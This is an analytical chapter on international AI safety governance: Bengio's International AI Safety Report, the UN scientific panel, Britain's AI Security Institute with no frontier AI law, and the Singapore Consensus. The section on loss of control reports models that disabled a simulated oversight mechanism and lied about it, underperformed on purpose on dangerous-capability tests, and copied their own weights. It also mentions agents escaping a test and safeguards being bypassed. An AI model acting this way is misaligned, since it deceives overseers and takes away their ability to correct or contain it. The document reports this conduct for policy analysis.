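The governments at the Bletchley Park summit asked for the report, and Britain does most of the administrative work. The British government commissioned it and houses the secretariat in its AI Security Institute, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a copy of the official press release. Nine of the 14 people in the secretariat for the 2026 edition worked at the AI Security Institute, and the other five worked at Mila, Bengio's institute. The British state also owns the copyright, so it presumably pays much of the cost.

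That does not give Britain control of the text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how they produced the latest edition:

1. The writers drafted their sections, and outside specialists commented on them.
2. The writers sent a combined draft to an Expert Advisory Panel, to 24 senior advisers and to reviewers from industry and civil society.
3. The writers decided which comments to accept, and Bengio took final responsibility for the result.

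Governments give input through the panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The panel gives only technical feedback, so a nominee from China or Saudi Arabia can point out a mistake but can't remove a paragraph. More than 100 experts contributed to the report.

The writers also make no policy recommendations. This lets a government take part without committing to anything, which is probably why countries as different as China, Ukraine and Israel all nominated somebody. The writers do sometimes come close to making them. They end their section on loss of control with a list of decisions that governments face, such as whether to have rules on the access and permissions that AI systems get, and an official who reads it will notice which options they thought worth mentioning.

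By contrast, governments help choose the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains. Each assessment takes six or seven years, which is too slow for AI. Bengio's team avoids this delay by not seeking government approval. But this means no government has endorsed the findings, so a minister who dislikes them can ignore them without contradicting anything the country has agreed to.

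### From the interim report to the 2026 edition

The team has published three reports and two shorter updates.

| Date | Edition | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | Capabilities, risks and technical safeguards |
| January 2025 | First full report | The same, with a wide range of risks that included bias, privacy and copyright |
| October 2025 | First update | New capabilities, biological and cyber risks, problems of oversight |
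| November 2025 | Second update | Safeguards and companies' safety frameworks |
| February 2026 | Second full report | Risks that arise from the most capable models |

The interim report came out just before the AI summit in Seoul, and the first full report came out before the summit in Paris. According to an encyclopedia entry on the *International AI Safety Report*, 96 experts worked on the first full edition. The team then concluded that the field was "advancing far too fast for a single annual report", as quoted in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

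The updates are short enough for a busy official to read, and they contain figures. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in November, reports that skilled attackers who get ten tries can still bypass a model's safeguards about half the time, and that the number of companies with a published safety framework more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12. Both findings are relevant to anyone deciding whether to rely on companies' promises.

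### Loss of control in three editions

The report's discussion of loss of control best shows how its writers handle disagreement, since some experts consider this the worst danger from AI and others consider it science fiction.

Between 2024 and 2026, the International AI Safety Report moved its definition of loss of control away from society's growing dependence on AI and towards what an AI system itself does. In May 2024 it described scenarios in which society could no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even after it became clear that they were doing harm. In January 2025 it described AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. By February 2026 the definition required that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The 2026 section on loss of control leaves out cases where people gradually hand over their decisions to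 machines, some of which the report discusses under human autonomy.

The description of expert opinion changed as well. The first two reports sorted experts into three camps: those who found loss-of-control scenarios implausible, those who found them likely, and those who thought the odds fairly low but the possible harm too severe to ignore. The 2026 edition describes only two groups, experts who find the scenarios implausible and experts who think them likely enough to deserve attention given their severity. Readers can no longer tell that some experts expect loss of control to happen, so the disagreement looks smaller than it is.

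On the other hand, the 2026 edition is much clearer about what the experts disagree on. Three things would have to come together:

- AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control.
- They would need a tendency to use it.
- People would have to deploy them where they could do serious damage.

Sceptics argue that AI will never become capable enough, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. More evidence could weaken either argument, so presenting these arguments describes the dispute better than counting the people on each side.

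Some of that evidence now exists. In one experiment, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then lied about it. In other experiments, models scored lower on tests of dangerous abilities after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. At least one model copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to a new server. Bengio told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

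The International AI Safety Report still concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. The worrying behaviour had appeared in laboratories, and the models usually got caught or failed in basic ways. For example, they could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and they lost track of long tasks. The conclusion had therefore hardly changed since 2024, even though the evidence had changed. That caution makes the report hard to call alarmist, and may be one reason so many governments are comfortable with it.

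Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. The incident did not meet the report's definition of loss of control, because OpenAI was able to stop the agents. But it happened outside the laboratory, and an official who relied on the February text would have had badly outdated information by August.

### Who wrote the 2026 edition

The report lists 33 writers. The table counts each of them once, by the affiliation printed beside the name. The 33 include the lead writers, chapter leads, core writers and writing group, but not Bengio, the advisers or the reviewers.

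| Affiliation | Senior writers | Writing group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| AI safety organisations | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Research institutes | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Others, including independents | 1 | 4 | 5 |

"AI safety organisations" means groups that mainly study the risks or the future course of advanced AI. The ten writers come from SaferAI, the KIRA Center, Forethought (two writers), Telic Research, Epoch AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Concordia AI and Apollo Research. Including Epoch AI and Telic Research is debatable. Epoch, for instance, mostly measures trends in AI. Excluding both leaves eight writers.

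So safety organisations supplied between a quarter and a third of the writers, but only two of the nine senior ones. That is a large share for a few small organisations, though they could not have imposed a text that the academics opposed. The count also misses some of their influence. It doesn't show who funds the research done at universities, and it excludes Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, who advised Bengio while the team planned the edition.

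Well-known sceptics took part too. Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, are Princeton computer scientists who argue that AI is a normal technology that will spread slowly. Other senior advisers included the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects only modest gains from AI, and Alondra Nelson, who led the White House office behind Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Their involvement makes it harder to claim that one movement captured the report, though it doesn't prove that the writers acted on what the advisers said.

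The informal reviewers include the former OpenAI director Helen Toner and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, both of whom have been attacked in America for their links to EA money or organisations. The British secretariat named them in a document with a foreword by a British minister, and there is no sign that any of the 29 governments objected.

### Too much catastrophe and too little force

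The 2026 edition gives European rights groups a new reason to complain that catastrophic risks get too much attention. Bengio and colleagues limited it to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They kept loss of control but dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. The EU code also kept loss of control while giving less weight to rights groups' concerns.

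The writers answer that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that other bodies, including a new UN panel, now cover the broader concerns. That is a fair defence of a specialist report, but it is less convincing when readers take the report as a guide to AI's dangers in general, as its title rather encourages them to do.

Catastrophic risks do not dominate the report, however. In the chapter on risks, which is about 50 pages long, loss of control has the longest section, at eight pages, and biological and chemical weapons get seven. Most of the rest covers fraud, fake sexual images, manipulation, cyberattacks, unreliable systems, jobs and people's dependence on chatbots. A critic could still object to the choice of chair and advisers. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known scientists who warn that AI could escape human control, are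 all involved. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and thinks the fear of extinction is nonsense, is not listed as a contributor.

The report's lack of force is harder to defend, because a government that disregards it risks nothing, while a company that disregards the EU code risks trouble with a regulator. Bengio seems to accept this. He told Transformer that, with slow progress on managing the risks, it was up to policymakers to act. Speaking for himself, he said an international agreement was in countries' own interest because each would want the others to follow rules, as with nuclear weapons. He expected no treaty from the summit in India that February, but thought such meetings helped countries coordinate informally. That may be true, but informal coordination is very hard to observe, so it is a convenient kind of influence to claim.

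### The United States declines to sign

The American government backed the 2025 edition, which named the Department of Commerce. American officials commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to sign the final version, as Bengio confirmed when it came out. The United States is not listed among the countries that nominated panel members.

The refusal meant that the report lacked the American government's name, but this was largely symbolic because the report did not depend on American support. Bengio commented mildly that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better". The team also kept its American expertise. Nine of the 14 university writers worked at American universities, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the text.

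Nobody outside the administration knows why it refused. Signing would have committed it to very little, since the report makes no recommendations and includes a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent any government's views. That suggests the administration objected to being associated with the project at all, perhaps because of the subject, the people involved or the international format.

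EA stigma is a possible reason, since David Sacks had begun attacking the "Doomer Industrial Complex" about three months earlier. But the United States was also leaving other international agreements and bodies at the time, including the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. Nine days after the report appeared, the United States voted against a UN panel on AI whose work ranges from farming to minority languages. An administration that disliked international bodies on AI in general would have made the same choices about the report and the panel, whatever it thought of effective altruism.

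### The UN's own scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its 40 members on 12 February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

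The American objections were about sovereignty. The US representative called the panel a "significant overreach" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. AP (2026) reports that an American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, also refused to cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and criticised how the UN had picked the panel's members. According to Secretary-General António Guterres, the members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. Bengio was one of them, but neither account reports that the Americans mentioned him or effective altruism.

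Bengio now co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Like the International AI Safety Report, the panel summarises existing research every year and doesn't tell governments what to do. Its remit is broader and includes human rights, education and economic development, but excludes military uses of AI.

Developing countries had wanted governments to have some link to the panel's administration and more say in nominating experts, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Tony Oweke, who describes this dispute in a Council on Foreign Relations article, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so his account comes from one side. He warns that scientists who are completely cut off from governments can become irrelevant to them. He also doubts that the panel can stay free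 of industry influence, because four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

The panel's first report came out on 1 July 2026 and reflects a lot of safety researchers' thinking. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions. In a statement quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio went a bit further and said that science could not rule out catastrophic harm as capabilities grow. Loss of control takes up only a small part of the report, but it is now in a document by scientists from every region of the world.

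### Who uses the report

The UN panel is the clearest user of the International AI Safety Report. Its preliminary report cites the 2026 edition for at least five claims, including one about the "evidence dilemma", which Bengio's team had made central to its own work. The dilemma arises because AI changes faster than scientists can study it. According to Bengio and colleagues, a government that acts too early may get stuck with measures that don't work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

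The UN panel kept the idea but put more weight on the risk of waiting. It warns that governments that wait may find it too late to intervene, but says only that those acting now must do so with too little evidence, and no longer mentions the harm that bad early rules could do. Safety researchers who want governments to act soon will prefer the UN's version, though the original describes the dilemma more honestly.

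These citations show that the report's content spread, but they are not independent praise. Bengio chairs one body and co-chairs the other, and Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, both senior advisers to his report, sit on the UN panel, so they could be expected to cite their own work. Researchers also used the first full report as the starting point for the Singapore Consensus, an agenda for AI safety research. The interim report had drawn the attention of at least one opponent, Senator Ted Cruz, who attacked it in his 2024 letter.

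Citations of the International AI Safety Report do not show that it changed decisions. The best evidence that it influenced a law comes from California. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on frontier AI. Their June 2025 report drew on the International AI Safety Report, and legislators mentioned the group's work in the opening findings of SB 53. But Rishi Bommasani worked on both reports, and Scott Wiener had been trying to pass an AI safety law since before the first full edition of the international report existed, and would very likely have tried again without it. It is hard to name a law, budget or testing programme anywhere that would clearly be different if Bengio's team had not written the report.

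The report has still proved fairly durable. A Conservative British government commissioned it, and a Labour minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote another shortly before his country hosted the summit in February. The UN panel was still relying on the report in July, well after the American refusal.

The UN panel may be the International AI Safety Report's next rival for governments' attention. The panel's members serve until February 2029, and its next annual report is to inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. The International AI Safety Report has a narrower subject and more room for technical detail, but it depends on Britain continuing to provide a secretariat. If governments decide they need only one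 annual assessment of AI, the UN's has the stronger mandate, and Bengio would still co-chair the panel.

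## The United Kingdom: researchers inside government, without a frontier AI law

The British institute that houses the secretariat of Bengio's report has many more technical specialists than the unit in the EU's AI Office that enforces the EU's safety chapter. But it has no legal power to make a company share a model, answer a question or delay a launch. The governments of three prime ministers from two parties have funded the institute, but none has passed a law on frontier AI.

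### How researchers became civil servants

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper on what it called a pro-innovation approach to AI. A white paper is a policy statement that usually comes before a bill, but no bill followed this one. The government asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines and data protection, to apply five broad principles in their own fields, and argued that rushing to legislate would burden business. This left much the same gap for general-purpose models that the Future of Life Institute had found in the EU's first draft.

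Sunak's emphasis shifted toward safety within about three months. In April his government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the models behind ChatGPT and its rivals, intended to serve British competitiveness as much as safety. On 24 May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and afterwards his office listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. In June he announced a summit on AI safety and said the three companies had promised the government early or priority access to their models. In its *Business Appointment Application* (2025), ACOBA, the committee that vetted former ministers' new jobs, described him as the driving force behind the summit.

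Researchers deserve some credit for this, since Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had both begun to warn publicly about AI that spring. But Sunak also discussed the danger with the heads of three AI companies, so it is hard to say who persuaded him.

He chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair what became the Frontier AI Taskforce. In an April essay in the Financial Times, Hogarth had called for slowing the race to "God-like AI". He had also invested in AI companies, including Anthropic, and the government said he had agreed to steps to manage the conflicts of interest. The government copied the taskforce's design from the team that bought Britain's Covid vaccines. In *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, Coleman and Lawrence attribute the vaccine team's success to clear targets, a protected budget, quick approval from ministers and permission to take risks.

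Hogarth has said that the government had just one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived. He recruited from universities and AI companies, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Leung had earlier worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

The hiring rules helped the institute recruit. Its adverts for technical posts have offered £65,000 to £145,000 a year, combining a civil service salary with an allowance for scarce skills. They have also encouraged applications from people who don't meet the civil service's usual nationality requirements. This gave Britain an advantage over Brussels, which can hire only EU citizens. By 2025 the institute counted more than 100 technical staff.

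All of this continued after the press exposés of October 2023. At the Bletchley Park summit the following month, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

### What the institute does with a model

Testers need the company's consent to test a model before release. The company decides which model to share, how long before the launch, and on what terms. The testers usually reach the model through a private connection to the company's computers. For some tests they need a version with fewer safeguards, to find out what the model could do if someone bypassed the safeguards.

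They check whether the model can help people make biological or chemical weapons, whether it can break into computer networks, and whether it can act on its own in ways its operators can't control. They also attack the safeguards to see how long these hold.

The company sees the findings and can fix problems before launch. The government sees them too, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has told Parliament that the institute works with the national security community (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The public sees only some of them, partly because a full account of how to misuse a model would help people who want to misuse it. The institute does not certify models as safe, and it has said since 2023 that it is not a regulator.

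In the spring of 2026, for example, it tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from scouting the network to taking it over. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and getting through 22 steps on average. The network had no security staff defending it, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could take over a well-defended company. But many companies are not well defended, and the test let the British government judge the danger without relying on Anthropic's account.

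A company that refuses to share a model faces no penalty. The institute can still test the model after launch, as any customer can, but by then criminals can use it too. This was a problem at first. In April 2024, Politico reported that most leading companies were still not letting the institute test their models before release, despite their promises at Bletchley Park.

Access has improved a great deal since. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published the results of their joint pre-release test of a new Claude model. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) says the British institute was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Cavanaugh was a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which is friendly to the institute, but a minister made a similar claim in the House of Lords in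 June 2026. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister said the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to see both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before release.

The institute lost its access that same month, though Anthropic was still willing to share its models. Trump imposed export controls on the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone. The restrictions lasted three weeks. Coleman and Lawrence conclude that even privileged access depends on politics in Washington. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that the institute later resumed testing major American models before release.

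A British law would not have helped in June, because no British court can make Anthropic break an American export ban. Such a law would help when a company could legally share but didn't want to, and so far the institute has relied on such cases being uncommon.

### Goodwill, gifts and Sunak's new job

Critics say an institute that depends on the companies' goodwill will hesitate to upset them. If it publishes a damning report, it may get access to the next model later, or for fewer days. There is no public evidence that it has softened a finding for this reason, but such evidence would be hard to find because the negotiations over access are private.

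The government answers that the voluntary system works. In March 2026 Narayan said the institute needed no extra statutory powers because the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong (Hersey, 2026, *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern*). That assurance is less convincing because Labour promised a law in 2024 and still hasn't published a bill.

The government has other dealings with the companies whose models it tests. In February 2025 it signed a non-binding memorandum with Anthropic. According to ACOBA, it covers the institute's research into security risks and the use of Claude in public services, so Anthropic is both a company under test and a possible supplier. In October 2026 the government announced a new AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) adds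 that OpenAI and Anthropic will support the lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits surely cost the companies less than that, but accepting them is awkward for a government that may one day have to tell those companies to withdraw a product.

Critics could also point to Sunak's own career. In September 2025 ACOBA, the committee on former ministers' jobs, considered his application to become a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. It saw a risk that he might know things that would help the company, and a risk that Anthropic might seem to be buying access to the government at a time of intense lobbying over AI regulation.

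Sunak replied that he had never met the company alone while in office and that it approached him only after he had stopped leading his party. He said he would advise on geopolitics and the world economy, not on British policy. He would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about Anthropic, and ACOBA concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward. It told him not to lobby the British government or initiate contact with it for Anthropic, and not to advise on government contracts. Anthropic promised in writing that other staff would deal with ministers.

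These are decent answers to the charge that Anthropic was rewarding Sunak. They are weaker answers to the concern that the job might influence later ministers, who can see that AI companies hire former prime ministers. The safeguards were also weak. ACOBA could not punish anyone who ignored its advice, and the government abolished it the next month. Its conditions on Sunak ran for two years from the day he left office, so they expired in July 2026, though as an MP he still may not lobby for pay.

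Sunak had joined the AI company with the best-known links to effective altruism. ACOBA assessed the risks of the appointment in ten pages without mentioning the movement. It was concerned about lobbying, as it would have been if he had joined a bank or an arms manufacturer.

### Two changes of prime minister

Labour won the July 2024 election, and Keir Starmer replaced Sunak as prime minister. Andy Burnham, also Labour, replaced Starmer in July 2026. The budget row below uses an AP comparison in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. It puts the American institute's budget at about $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

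| | Sunak, to July 2024 | Starmer, 2024–2026 | Burnham, since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £100 million to start the taskforce | Budget grows to roughly $80 million a year | Another £120 million |
| Senior people | Hogarth chairs, Irving and Leung join | Leung also becomes the prime minister's AI adviser | Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell direct the institute |
| Main concern | Catastrophic risk | Security, growth and British-owned AI | Living costs at first, human control of AI by November |
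| Frontier AI law | Too early | Promised, then postponed | International agreement first |

The extra £120 million is a lot for a body of this size. If spread over three years, it would add about £40 million a year.

Starmer's government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, three days after Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The timing made the new name look like a concession to Washington, and in its announcement the government didn't deny that the emphasis had changed.

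When the government dropped "safety", a word that annoyed the Americans, from the institute's name, it kept the staff and most of the research programme. The institute dropped bias from its agenda, as happened with the EU's code and Bengio's 2026 report, and added a team on criminal uses of AI. But it kept studying whether people can control advanced systems. In July 2025, five months after the name change, it launched a £15 million fund for research on AI alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. The fund's partners include a Canadian government body, Amazon and Anthropic, according to ACOBA.

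The larger change under Starmer was in what ministers talked about. Hersey writes that by March 2026 they had put "AI sovereignty", Britain's ability to develop its own technology, ahead of safety. The institute carried on, but ministers had less interest in turning its findings into rules.

Burnham at first looked likely to continue this. AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him in July, according to the Financial Times (quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). He abolished the science department that housed the institute, but let Narayan attend Cabinet. He also set up a new AI taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser. Ollie Ilott, one of the institute's founding directors, runs the taskforce. Coleman and Lawrence want it to concentrate on securing Britain's access to advanced AI, so Ilott's appointment doesn't mean safety is its priority.

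In November, the institute's directors wrote to Andy Burnham, a Labour prime minister who had been in office for four months (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). One of the directors, Henry de Zoete, had advised Sunak on AI. As quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems.

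Burnham read their conclusion out to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he calls for international agreement on four points:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
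- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

In this case government scientists told Prime Minister Burnham what worried them, and within days he made it the first of his international demands. But a cyberattack had also just forced Britain's welfare ministry to take services offline, and Burnham said that AI tools had enabled it. The Week quotes the writer Tom Ough, who thinks it took both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

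### The bill that has not appeared

While Labour was in opposition, Kyle said it would legislate to put the voluntary codes "on a statutory footing" and make the companies release their safety data, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*. He also said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. In February 2024, the Conservatives responded to the consultation on their white paper. They conceded that every country would eventually need to legislate, but said it was too soon to do so. Meanwhile, they offered research funding, including nearly £90 million for nine university hubs, as PoliticsHome reported.

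Labour's manifesto that summer promised binding regulation for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. After the election, Starmer's government was expected to include an AI bill in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws. Ministers pulled the bill at the last minute without saying why, according to GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer*. The King said only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

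The reasons for the delay changed over time. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers were holding the bill back partly to stay in step with the Trump administration, and that they feared the bill would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. That summer the government talked about a broader bill that would also cover copyright. This addition was likely to slow the bill down, because musicians and publishers were already in dispute with technology companies over copyright.

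By 2026 Narayan was defending the lack of a bill as a policy. According to Westminster Brief, he told MPs that the government was building expertise in the institute, encouraging private firms that check AI systems, and regulating AI "at the point of use". The Conservative white paper of 2023 proposed roughly the same approach to regulation.

The summer's accidents put pressure on this position. On 4 September the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to Narayan about the OpenAI agents that had escaped their test (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later the government published an update on its AI policy that included no frontier AI bill. A week after that, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses, called for comprehensive AI legislation. It had questioned Narayan, Google, Microsoft and Meta, according to the UK Parliament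 transcript. The government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators.

In between, Narayan gave a stranger reason. He told an audience at Labour's conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. He said that Britain lacks the electricity and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer told Breese that the copyright claim overstated the law. A developer who trains on copyrighted work without a licence risks a civil lawsuit, but training on licensed material is legal. Narayan's argument also misses the purpose of a frontier AI law, which would be to protect people in Britain from models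 that companies build in California.

On 19 October the government took a step towards legal powers through an amendment to a cyber security bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again, with detailed rules to follow after consultation.

Commentators disagree about how much power the bill would give the government. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks it would let ministers inspect developers anywhere in the world, order tests of their models and punish those that refused. A developer could fall under the bill if, for example, an energy company relied on its model. Miller, whose company HelmGuard monitors its AI agents, describes in *Cyber security* a much smaller power to gather information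 when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. When the chair of the science committee asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

Both readings can be right, because ministers may intend to use a broadly worded clause narrowly. The detailed rules will determine how broadly it applies. Burnham has said that the bill doesn't fully deal with the wider problems of AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He wants common international principles before a British AI law, and has set no timetable for the law.

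Earlier in the autumn, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, had complained to ITPro that plans to "consider" and "explore" stronger protections contained no new power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. The amendment partly answers her first complaint, but in early December 2026 there was still no timetable and no obligation on developers.

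### Why Britain built an institute and no law

Economic growth is the simplest explanation. Britain wants AI companies to invest, and an institute that tests their models places little burden on them, while a law might lead them to invest elsewhere. Jirotka and Grieman (2025) attribute the government's hesitation to "the fear of hobbling a potential cash cow". This explanation fits the whole period, including the white paper, Labour's retreat and Narayan's speeches about sovereignty.

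Some evidence suggests that regulation can reduce a country's access to new models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so its existing rules or ordinary commercial reasons must account for the 7%. Even if the AI Act explained the whole difference between Britain and the EU, it would account for four releases in a hundred. Ministers could reasonably disagree about whether the power to recall a dangerous model is worth having that many releases delayed or withheld.

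American pressure explains the later delays better than the first, because ministers first pulled the bill in July 2024, when Joe Biden was president and his order on AI was still in force. The Guardian's report of February 2025 mentions American pressure, and the institute changed its name the same month. Later that year ControlAI, whose backers include the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, campaigned for Starmer to resist pressure from the United States, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

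Burnham's plan makes American opinion matter even more. The United States belongs to the G20, and Trump has dismissed the need for guardrails of this kind. If Britain won't legislate until the G20 agrees on principles, Trump can delay a British law by refusing to agree. Burnham has admitted, though, that the world may need to act before the summit in November 2027.

Companies lobbied too, though much of what they wanted was compatible with a strong institute. *Budget Bytes*, from the British technology trade body techUK, welcomes the extra £120 million as something techUK had asked for, which suggests that the industry did not fear the institute. Companies get expert testing without paying for it and some credibility with customers, and they can still refuse it. Lobbying can't fully explain why Britain has no frontier AI law, since a 2024 law gave the competition regulator new powers over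 the largest technology companies, who had fought hard against parts of it. On frontier AI, ministers and companies wanted much the same thing.

EA stigma is a poor explanation for the missing law. Labour made its promise after FTX, the OpenAI board crisis and British press coverage of the taskforce's EA ties. If those ties had put Labour off, it would presumably not have made the promise. Starmer then chose Leung as his adviser, despite her years at an institute with EA roots, while his government was postponing the bill. A campaign backed by a well-known AI safety donor also won public support from many MPs and peers. None of the reasons that ministers gave or reporters found for the delay involved EA.

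EA's bad reputation could still have hurt the bill indirectly. Some of Trump's advisers dislike AI regulation partly because they associate it with effective altruists, so a British minister who wanted to please them might drop a bill without having any opinion of EA. This explanation doesn't fit the first two delays very well, because Sacks and others began attacking EA regularly only in late 2025. It is more plausible for 2026, when the White House was attacking the movement by name and Burnham decided to seek American agreement first.

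## Singapore, China, Japan, South Korea and India: institutes and research agendas

Singapore, like Britain, has an AI safety institute but no frontier AI law. Its government has twice invited safety researchers to agree on which problems in AI safety most need research, which is a different role from the one they have in London. China, Japan, South Korea and India have each done something different, so the five countries don't share a single approach.

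### How the Singapore Consensus came about

On 26 April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss AI safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta sent staff, and so did the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes and several Chinese universities. The Singapore Consensus, which they published in May, describes technical problems that scientists must solve before people can safely rely on advanced AI.

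According to Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), a planning committee of eight drafted *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* from the International AI Safety Report and research agendas already published by companies, governments and academics. Everyone at the conference could comment on the draft, in writing or in person. The writers then revised it over several rounds and tried to keep to points on which most participants agreed.

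Five of the eight committee members worked in North America: Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj at Mila, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song at Berkeley, and Max Tegmark at MIT. Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin worked at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University was the only member who worked in Singapore. Singapore's government had more influence over the writing, because two of the five writing coordinators, Lee Wan Sie and Vanessa Wilfred, were officials of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which is in charge of the country's digital economy.

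The Consensus divides the research into three areas:

- Risk assessment means finding out how likely and how severe a harm would be. Researchers need better tests of dangerous abilities, more precise measurements, and secure ways for outsiders to examine a model without being able to steal it.
- Development means building a system that is trustworthy from the start. Engineers specify what it should do, design it, and then verify that it does what they specified.
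- Control means monitoring a system in use and stepping in when it goes wrong. In 2025 this area also included tracking AI models across the whole economy and helping society adapt to them.

The first area has a separate heading for assessing loss-of-control risk. Chinese academics, American companies and Singaporean officials therefore all contributed to a text that includes the risk experts disagree about most.

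Rival companies and countries could agree on so much partly because they had what Song and colleagues call areas of mutual interest. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information, because a crash makes people afraid to fly in either company's planes. Similarly, a good test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon gives its inventor little commercial advantage and makes everyone safer. The argument works well for tests and standards but is weaker for methods of controlling AI agents, because a company whose agents reliably follow instructions can sell more of them and may prefer to keep its methods secret.

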